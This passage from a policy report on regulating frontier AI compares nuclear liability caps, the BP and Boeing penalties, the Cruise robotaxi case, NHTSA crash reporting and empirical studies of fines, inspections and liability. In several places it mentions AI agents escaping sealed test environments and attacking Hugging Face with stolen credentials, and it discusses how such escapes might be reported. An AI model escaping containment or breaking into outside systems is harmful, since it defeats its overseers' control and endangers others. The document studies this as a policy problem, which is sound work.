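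By the time the last litigation ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of what they had available. The speed of the first payments counts in the act's favour, since a negligence suit would have taken years and might have failed where the loss was only financial. But no American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly 95 retrospective premiums would be collected.

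### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics argue that the cap lets nuclear companies avoid insuring against the worst accidents, leaving victims or taxpayers to pay part of the cost. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

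Supporters reply that the act gives victims a dependable source of money. A utility worth $5 billion could not pay a $15 billion claim by itself, but the shared fund could. Bankruptcy would have limited that utility's payments anyway, so its victims gain far more from the fund than they lose from the cap. The subsidy is larger for a company worth $50 billion, because the cap protects assets that victims could otherwise have claimed.

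Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reduced this to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at roughly $600,000 in 2008.

The cap on nuclear liability is a subsidy, since it relieves companies of a cost they would otherwise face, and its size depends heavily on how likely a terrible accident is. If an accident costs $90 billion, the cap leaves about $74 billion unpaid. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 per reactor each year, the expected shortfall is $740,000 per reactor a year. At one in 10,000, it is $7.4 million. On the lower estimates, the subsidy is small for what victims get in return. Nobody can make the same judgement about AI, because estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by much more than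 a factor of ten.

### A shared fund for a handful of developers

The AIUC report outlines an AI version of Price-Anderson with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS favours a similar design, with a layer of federal money above the industry's, and wants Congress to prepare it but introduce it in stages. CSIS argues that if the private market develops well, the federal layer would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a promise to pay for a catastrophe can make developers less careful even if the government never has to pay.

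The nuclear industry spreads its $15 billion over 95 reactors. With five frontier AI developers, a $20 billion fund would require $4 billion from each. The developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt, leaving the other four to pay $5 billion each. They might also struggle to pay if customers had stopped trusting AI or the government had ordered all developers to stop work.

One advantage of a small group is that each member has a strong reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. AI developers that might owe $4 billion for a rival's mistake would want similar inspections. But they compete more directly than utilities in different regions do, so they would hesitate to show each other their unreleased models. Independent inspectors could examine all five developers and report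 only the safety problems. Fees should also rise with each developer's risk, because equal fees would make careful developers subsidise reckless ones.

CSIS also points out that nuclear reactors have known locations and a single regulator, while thousands of businesses use the same AI model and could suffer separate losses from one defect. This makes it hard to decide when the fund should pay. In a $1.4 billion coverage dispute, Merck and its insurers litigated for years over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war before they settled. The nuclear design is much better suited to cases where an AI model escapes from a developer's own test, since the source is a known company and the harm can be traced to one event. Congress could start with a fund for those accidents and leave defects in released products to ordinary insurance.

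### What BP paid for Deepwater Horizon

The oil company BP caused a disaster that it was rich enough to pay for. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. By 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion before tax.

| Type of payment | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Clean-up and emergency response | $14 billion |
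| Civil penalties: $5.5 billion for water pollution, $525 million for misleading investors | $6 billion |
| Criminal fine of $1.26 billion and other payments under the guilty plea | $4 billion |
| Damages for harm to nature | Up to $8.8 billion |
| Economic losses of state and local governments | Up to $5.9 billion |
| Claims by businesses and individuals, legal and other costs | $26 billion |

The last figure is the total minus the others. Civil penalties and the criminal settlement made up about 15 per cent of the cost. Most of the money went on cleaning up the oil and compensating for the harm, so a regulator that could impose only penalties would have recovered a small part of the total.

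The civil penalty was still very large by the standards of AI law, because the Clean Water Act sets the maximum by the barrel. A judge found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf and that BP had been grossly negligent, which raised the maximum from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel, or $13.7 billion in total. BP settled for $5.5 billion. If Congress had set a fixed maximum in advance, as the state frontier AI laws do, it probably would not have chosen a figure in the billions.

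### Why the oil liability cap did not protect BP

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, makes the company responsible for a spill strictly liable. In 2010 it capped damages from an offshore well at $75 million, about a tenth of 1 per cent of what BP eventually paid. The cap did not protect BP, for several reasons:

- It applied only to damages, so BP owed the whole cost of the clean-up and could still face penalties and criminal fines.
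- It disappears if the company was grossly negligent, broke a federal safety rule or failed to cooperate with the clean-up.
- BP gave it up in 2010, after agreeing under pressure from President Obama to put $20 billion in a trust for claims.

BP was probably giving up little, because the later finding of gross negligence would have removed the cap anyway.

The act also uses the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a small tax on each barrel of oil. The fund can start paying for a clean-up at once, and can compensate victims when the polluter doesn't. It then tries to recover the money from the polluter. In 2010 it could spend no more than $1 billion on one spill, so it could not have covered the costs of Deepwater Horizon if BP had been unable to pay.

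Insurance covered almost none of the final cost. BP mostly insured itself through a captive, an insurance company it owned, which covered up to $700 million per accident, or around 1 per cent of that cost. BP could pay victims because it had earned more than $16 billion the year before, owned oil fields it could sell, and could spread its largest settlement over more than 15 years. An AI developer whose value rests on expected growth might have far less to sell after a disaster.

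The oil cap leaves careless companies less to pay than the nuclear cap does only if they have committed no serious fault. Price-Anderson's nuclear cap applies even to a grossly negligent operator. A fund for AI could combine the two approaches by paying victims immediately from all developers' contributions, then recovering as much as possible from a developer that had been grossly negligent or had broken a safety rule. Developers would still have a reason to be careful, and victims would not have to wait for a trial to determine how careless the developer had been.

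## Enforcement in aviation and automated driving

Insurance and compensation funds pay for disasters after they happen. Aviation regulators also work hard to learn about mistakes that almost caused a disaster, and they can ground an aircraft they no longer trust. Car regulators have similar powers over driverless vehicles, which, like AI agents, make their own decisions in public.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

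In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had recently made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but the airlines had no system for sharing such warnings. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a voluntary reporting programme the next spring. People would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, so the FAA soon asked NASA to run the programme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

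Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, mechanics or anyone else can report anything unsafe to NASA. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone.

The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way. It can then record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's licence if:

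- the violation was unintentional
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they reported it within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

A pilot who strays into closed airspace by mistake can therefore report it and keep flying. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA asks people not to send them. It forwards any it receives, with the reporter's name, to the FAA and to either accident investigators or the Justice Department.

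The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*, and has received over 1.5 million in total, according to Boldmethod, a pilot training site. These figures suggest that aviation workers trust the system, but they don't measure how many crashes it has prevented. They also don't show how common any particular mistake is, because reporting is voluntary.

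The FAA has a separate programme that waives civil penalties for airlines and manufacturers that disclose and correct their own violations. This is closer to what the state frontier AI laws lack, because those laws penalise the company rather than the engineer. A version of NASA's system could also be useful, because anonymity might help an engineer who notices agents escaping from a test. That engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear their employer, so a waiver of penalties would not help.

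### Why crash investigators do not assign blame

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or write a rule. Federal law bars claimants from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although courts admit the facts its investigators collected. Under international aviation rules, the purpose of an investigation is similarly to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame.

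One reason is that a mechanic who expects a lawsuit will say as little as possible. Another is that a court only has to decide whether the defendant was at fault, while an investigator looks for every change that might have prevented the crash, including changes at the regulator. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s partly because officials are poor judges of their own department's mistakes.

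Victims lose fairly little under this arrangement, because they can still use the facts and hire their own experts. It also does not protect a company that lies, since prosecutors can investigate the same crash separately.

### What the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing employees had misled the FAA about the software, and the pilots' manuals did not mention it.

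| Consequence | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the 737 MAX | March 2019 to November 2020 | Over $18 billion, by Boeing's estimate in January 2020 |
| Criminal penalty | January 2021 | $243.6 million |
| Payments to airlines under the criminal settlement | January 2021 | $1.77 billion, which overlaps with the cost of the grounding |
| Fund for victims' families under the same settlement | January 2021 | $500 million |
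| FAA civil penalty, mainly for unapproved sensors | May 2021 | $17 million |
| Civil penalty for misleading investors | September 2022 | $200 million |
| Second criminal settlement | May 2025 | $1.1 billion, including $445 million for families |

AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) breaks down the first criminal settlement. The penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion total, although the headline describes the whole sum as penalties. It matched what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training for pilots. By Becker's reasoning, a penalty of that size is too small to deter unless every offender is caught.

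The grounding cost Boeing far more than all the penalties together, but the FAA was slow to order it. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after most other countries had already done so.

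The criminal case against Boeing lasted almost five years. Under the 2021 settlement, prosecutors would drop the charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States if Boeing kept to the agreement for three years. In May 2024 they decided that it had not. That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million fine, spend at least $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor (JURIST, *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case*, 2024). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because of how the government planned to choose the monitor.

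In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) said a conviction could have endangered the company's federal contracts. The new deal also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. Judge O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but concluded that he had no authority to refuse it (Claims Journal, 2025). He dismissed the case that November.

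In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected an appeal by the victims' families, holding that the department had not violated their rights. The families' lawyer complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had ruled their challenge to the first settlement premature in 2023 and was now ruling it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case.

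The families did better in the civil courts. Congress has limited lawsuits over older small aircraft, but not over airliners like the MAX. Boeing has settled nearly all the claims, mostly for undisclosed sums. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded about $28 million to one passenger's family, compared with an average of about $1.4 million per victim from the 2021 fund.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded similar aircraft for about three weeks and limited MAX production to 38 a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a civil penalty of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident, less than a tenth of the price of one aircraft. If a MAX sells for $50 million, building one fewer each month delays $600 million of revenue a year. The production limit cost Boeing little at first, because the company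 was struggling to build even 38 a month, but it prevented Boeing from increasing production before the FAA was satisfied with the company's quality.

### The Cruise robotaxi crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

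The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical trouble stopped that part from playing. The company's written report that afternoon and a second report on 11 October also left it out. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first reported the dragging on 3 November.

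But Cruise had also sent NHTSA a copy of the full video on 3 October, which makes it unlikely that the company planned to hide the dragging. An outside law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. However, in the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepts responsibility for providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation.

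California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted fastest, suspending Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and calling the cars a danger to the public. It also said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise denied. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Newsday). Its chief executive resigned in November.

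| Consequence for Cruise | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of its California permits | October 2023 | No driverless service, and so no fares |
| Settlement with the pedestrian | Reported in May 2024 | Reportedly $8 million to $12 million |
| Fine from California's utilities commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA civil penalty | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine | November 2024 | $500,000 |
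| GM's decision to stop funding robotaxis | December 2024 | End of a business on which GM had spent over $10 billion |

The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, much less than the reported settlement with the pedestrian. The suspension cost the most by far, though it did not account for the whole $10 billion. Cruise was already losing huge sums, and GM blamed growing competition and the time and money the business still needed. But the suspension took away Cruise's main market and much of its public support while its rival Waymo kept driving.

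The $1.5 million penalty was close to the total at NHTSA's maximum daily rate. Federal law counts each day of a reporting violation separately, and the maximum in 2025 was $27,874 a day. The first report was incomplete for 31 days and the second for 23, which comes to just over $1.5 million at that rate. The consent order does not explain how NHTSA chose the figure. Two violations of the duty to report under California's frontier AI law would carry a similar maximum, $2 million.

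The order's other terms were probably more useful. For two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand or cut back. It also had to meet with NHTSA every quarter, with GM's representatives present. California's frontier AI law does not give the attorney general the power to impose this kind of continuing supervision, though he could ask for it in a settlement.

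The criminal charge depended on a federal law against falsifying records to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. AI has no federal equivalent of NHTSA. If it did, a developer that lied to that agency would face the same charge. California's AI developers report to a state agency, so a false report would normally fall outside the federal law.

### The federal order on automated vehicle crashes

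Cruise had to file its reports under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets two deadlines for reporting:

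| Deadline | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user | The same events, or a vehicle towed away |
| The 15th of the next month | No report | Other crashes with over $1,000 of property damage, and some with less |

The maximum penalty is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. For a California AI developer, the period starts only when it discovers the incident. The order also covers prototypes, so a company cannot avoid it by arguing that a vehicle is not yet on sale. OpenAI might make a similar argument about an experimental model under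 the EU's AI Act.

The 2025 amendment loosened the rules. Previously, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and again on the tenth day. They also had to file every month even if they had nothing to report, and several companies often had to report the same crash. NHTSA removed these requirements and added the $1,000 threshold for minor damage. The changes seem sensible, except that five days is a long time to wait for a report of a death if the same software is running in thousands of other cars.

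The resulting data can't show which company's cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. If one company reports 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 20 in 2 million, the second company's crash rate is five times the first's, but the federal data would show only the number of crashes. Cars that send detailed data to their maker also generate more reports than cars whose maker learns of a crash only if the owner complains.

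Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the description of the crash. Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained in a June 2026 letter that Tesla was the only company to do this routinely (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also wanted NHTSA to collect mileage and reports of near misses, such as cars almost hitting children.

NHTSA had already rejected similar requests in May. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and objects that reporting near misses would add to companies' paperwork. These are weak reasons to leave out mileage, which the companies already know, but better reasons to leave out near misses, because a car that brakes for a child may be working properly.

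Crash reports filed under the order led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2024 into the performance of about 2.4 million Teslas in poor visibility. A year later the agency began auditing Tesla after finding that many of the company's reports described crashes from several months earlier (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). NHTSA now plans to make the order a permanent regulation, and the administration is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

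NHTSA expects some 110 companies to file about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking around two hours. A state office would get far fewer from a handful of AI developers, even if they had to report every break-in.

### General Motors' ignition switch

GM's earlier ignition switch scandal shows how much the size of a sanction depends on which law applies. A weak switch in some of its small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some GM employees had known about the problem for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in February 2014, although a better part would have cost less than a dollar more.

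| Payment | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA civil penalty | May 2014 | $35 million |
| Fund for people killed or injured | 2014 to 2015 | About $595 million |
| Criminal settlement | September 2015 | $900 million |

The $35 million was the most the law then allowed for late reporting of a defect, and GM took in that much revenue in about two hours. Sixteen months later, GM admitted in a criminal settlement that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and the public. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* describes the $900 million forfeiture and an independent monitor for the company's safety reporting. Prosecutors could demand 26 times as much as the regulator for much the same failure because their charges included fraud, to which the regulator's cap did not apply.

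The fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. It paid victims of crashes before GM's 2009 bankruptcy too, although GM argued that the bankruptcy shielded it from their lawsuits. An appeals court later rejected much of that argument. If the court had agreed with GM, some families would have received only what the company chose to offer.

Congress tripled the civil penalty cap to $105 million in December 2015, but only after a scandal had shown that the old cap was too low. Inflation adjustments have since raised it to $139 million, which now applies to crash reports. The $1 million caps in the state frontier AI laws may likewise stay in place until a scandal shows that they are too low.

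### What carries over to AI developers

Frontier AI, like aviation, has few companies, which makes them easy to inspect but difficult to punish severely. Boeing is one of only two large suppliers of jets to airlines, and the Pentagon depends on it too, so prosecutors had reason to avoid a conviction that might cripple it. Governments and businesses that come to rely on two or three AI developers will face the same problem. Sanctions that restrict one activity, like the limit on MAX production, are easier to use against such companies.

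In both industries, officials also struggle to understand the technology without the company's help. The FAA relied on Boeing to explain the MAX's software, and Boeing misled it. Cruise's description of its crash left out part of what the video showed. A developer could mislead officials in California's "short and plain statement" as easily as Cruise did in its reports, so a rule for AI incidents should require developers to hand over their logs as well as a summary.

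AI developers in the United States don't need a licence, so officials have none to suspend. Cruise lost its permits within 22 days, whereas California took four months after the attack on Hugging Face just to sue OpenAI. A licence for AI need not cover everything a company does. California still let Cruise test its cars with a human driver, and a state could similarly require a licence only for tests of hacking agents. It could then suspend that licence without cutting off people who use ChatGPT at work.

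AI also has no independent accident investigator. OpenAI set the limits of the outside study of the July attack, whereas an airline cannot limit an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. A similar board for AI would need the power to demand logs and interview staff. Its conclusions should not be used as evidence in damages suits, but the facts should remain available to victims. There are probably enough incidents to occupy a small team, though it would have to compete with developers to hire people who understand the models.

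The definition of an accident is the hardest part of these rules to copy for AI. NHTSA's order can use physical contact as the trigger for a report, which leaves companies little room for argument. An agent that logs in with a stolen password causes no physical damage, may look like an ordinary user, and can copy credentials that somebody misuses months later. A legislature could choose a trigger that shows up in a developer's own records, such as any unauthorised connection from a sealed test to an outside system. Some of those connections would be harmless, but the developer would not have to judge how dangerous each one was to know whether to report it.

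## Measured effects of fines, inspections and liability on safety

The Boeing and Cruise cases show what sanctions cost the two companies, but not how much safer the sanctions made them, because nobody knows what either company would have done without them. To measure the effect on safety, researchers need to compare sanctioned companies with similar ones that were not sanctioned. Economists have made such comparisons for paper mills, factories and small aircraft.

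There is no comparable study of AI developers. The first state frontier AI law took effect only in January 2026 and covers very few companies. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, and Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the internet, but both acted before any court had penalised them, so their actions are weak evidence of what a penalty would achieve.

### Fines at pulp and paper mills

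The best evidence on fines comes from water pollution. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses monthly records from 1988 to 1996 for 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Each mill had a permit that limited its discharges. The 23 authorities covered imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for breaking those limits.

Shimshack and Ward estimated how many violations each state would have had without a given fine, allowing for inspections and differences between mills. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because they had seen the regulator was willing to fine. This effect on other mills shrank to about 27 per cent in the second year.

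These mills behaved as deterrence theory predicts, unlike the parents in Haifa. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect. This suggests that letters like the one fifteen attorneys general sent to OpenAI may have little effect, although those officials could also sue.

The size of a fine seemed to matter less than whether there was one. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 10 per cent larger fine reduces violations by only about 1 per cent. But their estimate also reflects the difference between years with a fine and years without one, so it is a poor guide to the effect of fines in the billions.

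Only eight of the authorities imposed any of the 24 fines, which is a narrow basis for such a large effect. About 98 per cent of mills already complied in an average month, so a two-thirds cut in violations meant a fall from roughly two per hundred mills to fewer than one.

The mills also reported their own discharges, so a mill that feared a fine might have falsified its figures. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. Employees could go to prison for lying, which probably discouraged false reports.

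Fines also tend to follow bad periods, after which violations might have fallen anyway. That natural decline is unlikely to explain the whole result, because a mill's bad periods usually faded within about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

### Random inspections of workplaces

Inspectors usually visit dangerous workplaces first, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoided much of this problem in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012) by studying workplaces that California had picked at random for inspection. They compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited.

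Injury rates fell 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26 per cent. The estimate for injury rates is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections* was also not a true experiment. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's review, the researchers did not have the list from which California drew its names, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The department rates the evidence as "moderate". The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so part of the measured fall in injuries could in principle come from workers claiming less often.

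The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, used a lottery to decide which of its most hazardous workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, uses that lottery to measure the effect of inspections across 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over about four years, and the reduction was 4 per cent where OSHA carried out the inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

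*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, puts the reduction higher, at 9 per cent over five years. Part of the gap may arise because OSHA eventually inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected, and the lower figure does not adjust for this. But the lower figure is safer to rely on because the researchers had committed to its method in advance.

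Inspections look cheap even by the lower figure. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

### Press releases about violations

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Johnson (2020) used this rule in *Regulation by Shaming* to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the penalty itself. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace penalized $41,000 was much like one penalized $39,000, but was far more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

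The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that after OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within about five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations. Slides by Johnson (2022) report improvements up to 50 kilometres away. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same result as one press release, because a release reaches so many employers.

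The figure of 210 is uncertain. Johnson (2017), in an earlier draft, gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. A more serious problem is that OSHA records violations only where it inspects, and a press release might change which workplaces it inspects next, as Johnson acknowledges in an appendix. However, serious accidents also became less common nearby, and those normally prompt an inspection with or without publicity.

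Compliance improved only where unions were strong, which suggests that employers feared how their workers would react to the news. Few AI engineers belong to a union, but they are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, so they may have similar power if they choose to use it. However, newspapers already write about OpenAI every day, so an official announcement would add most when it revealed a breach that reporters had not discovered. California currently keeps incident reports confidential, which prevents such announcements.

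### Laws that make companies disclose data breaches

By the end of 2009, 45 American states required companies to tell people when someone had stolen or exposed their personal data. The states had adopted these laws in different years, so researchers could compare identity theft in states with and without them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

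Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that the researchers' first version of this estimate, with data up to 2007, was a reduction of only 2 per cent. The complaints cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets, so Romanosky and colleagues had to assume that the laws did not affect thefts that did not come from breaches. They could not check which thefts came from breaches because many victims do not know how the thief got their data (56 per cent in one survey).

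Researchers also could not count breaches directly, because breach notification laws made companies reveal breaches that they would previously have kept quiet. A wider duty to report AI incidents would have the same effect. The number of reported incidents would probably jump in the first year even if models were becoming safer, and critics might wrongly conclude that the law had failed.

The laws could have worked in two ways. People who received a warning could freeze their credit or close an account, and companies could have improved their security to avoid sending such warnings. The study does not separate the two effects. If most of the benefit came from people acting on the warnings, California's frontier AI law will miss much of it, because the law requires developers to report incidents to the state but not to victims.

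### Lawsuits against manufacturers

The best-known study of private liability found fewer accidents after victims lost the right to sue. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers of small aircraft once the aircraft was more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) followed a random sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. An aircraft's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 per cent, from 0.74 to 0.66 per cent, once its owner could no longer sue the manufacturer. In the published version the reduction is 13.6 per cent, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog that Tabarrok co-writes.

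Owners who could no longer expect compensation took more care. They stopped flying some of their aircraft, flew much less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok found almost the same fall in accidents when they looked only at aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987.

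The study measures only how owners and pilots responded, because the manufacturers had built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could not redesign them. It therefore does not show that suing manufacturers makes products more dangerous. It suggests that a business might supervise an AI agent more closely if it could not recover its losses from the developer. But Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents, so it could not choose how closely to supervise them.

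Evidence on how liability affects manufacturers' behaviour is weaker. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. Average liability costs raised research as a share of sales by 15 per cent, but very high costs reduced it. Research spending is an indirect measure of safety, and companies with novel, risky products may simply do more research and face more lawsuits. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (Viscusi, 2012) concedes that "sorting out causality remains difficult".

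Viscusi is sceptical of product liability in general and cites work by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd linking limits on lawsuits to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. Rubin and Shepherd compared states that adopted the limits with states that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Newer research on medical devices is more relevant to AI developers. The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* summarises a study in which lawsuits substantially slowed the launch of new devices. Devices launched after the lawsuits had fewer and less severe safety problems, and the companies appeared to put more of their research into safety. This is some evidence that liability improves design, though companies are often sued over their worst products, so the next ones might have been better anyway.

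Liability can also discourage useful products when it falls on suppliers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examined a sharp rise in the legal risk facing companies that sold plastics for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell substantially, while the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. If courts often held cloud computing companies liable for their customers' AI models, those companies might similarly stop serving small developers.

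### The results by instrument

| Instrument | Study | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Shimshack and Ward | About two-thirds fewer violations across the state in the next year | Only 24 fines, and self-reported data |
| Inspection | Levine and colleagues | 9.4 per cent fewer injuries | Researchers had to choose the comparison group |
| Inspection | Arnold Ventures | 4 per cent fewer serious injuries at inspected workplaces | Could be chance (7 per cent probability) |
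| Publicity | Johnson | Same improvement in compliance as 210 inspections | Violations recorded only where OSHA inspects |
| Duty to notify victims | Romanosky and colleagues | 6.1 per cent less identity theft from breaches | An earlier version found 2 per cent |
| Ending manufacturers' liability | Helland and Tabarrok | About 11 per cent fewer accidents | Measures users' care, not manufacturers' |
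| Liability costs | Viscusi and Moore | 15 per cent more research relative to sales, at average costs | Measures research, not safety |
| Lawsuits over medical devices | Cato Institute | Slower launches, but fewer and less severe safety problems afterwards | Sued companies might have improved anyway |

The largest percentages in the table are for violations, and the effects on injuries are much smaller. Fines and publicity may therefore have less of an advantage over inspections than they appear to, because an employer can correct many violations that were never likely to hurt anyone. AI developers might likewise respond to a fine by fixing their paperwork first.

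### Frequent accidents and rare disasters

Researchers could measure these effects because workplace injuries and identity thefts are common. If each of five AI developers had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a new law halved it, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 61 per cent to 78 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law worked.

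Researchers could instead study smaller incidents, such as escapes from test environments. This helps only if the precautions that prevent small incidents also prevent large ones, and they may not. Before the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, its crew had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. Escapes are probably a better warning sign than ordinary injuries on an oil rig, since an agent that can escape from a test could also escape while pursuing a more dangerous goal. They are much less useful for judging the risk that a customer will use a model to build a weapon.

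### Few companies and hidden violations

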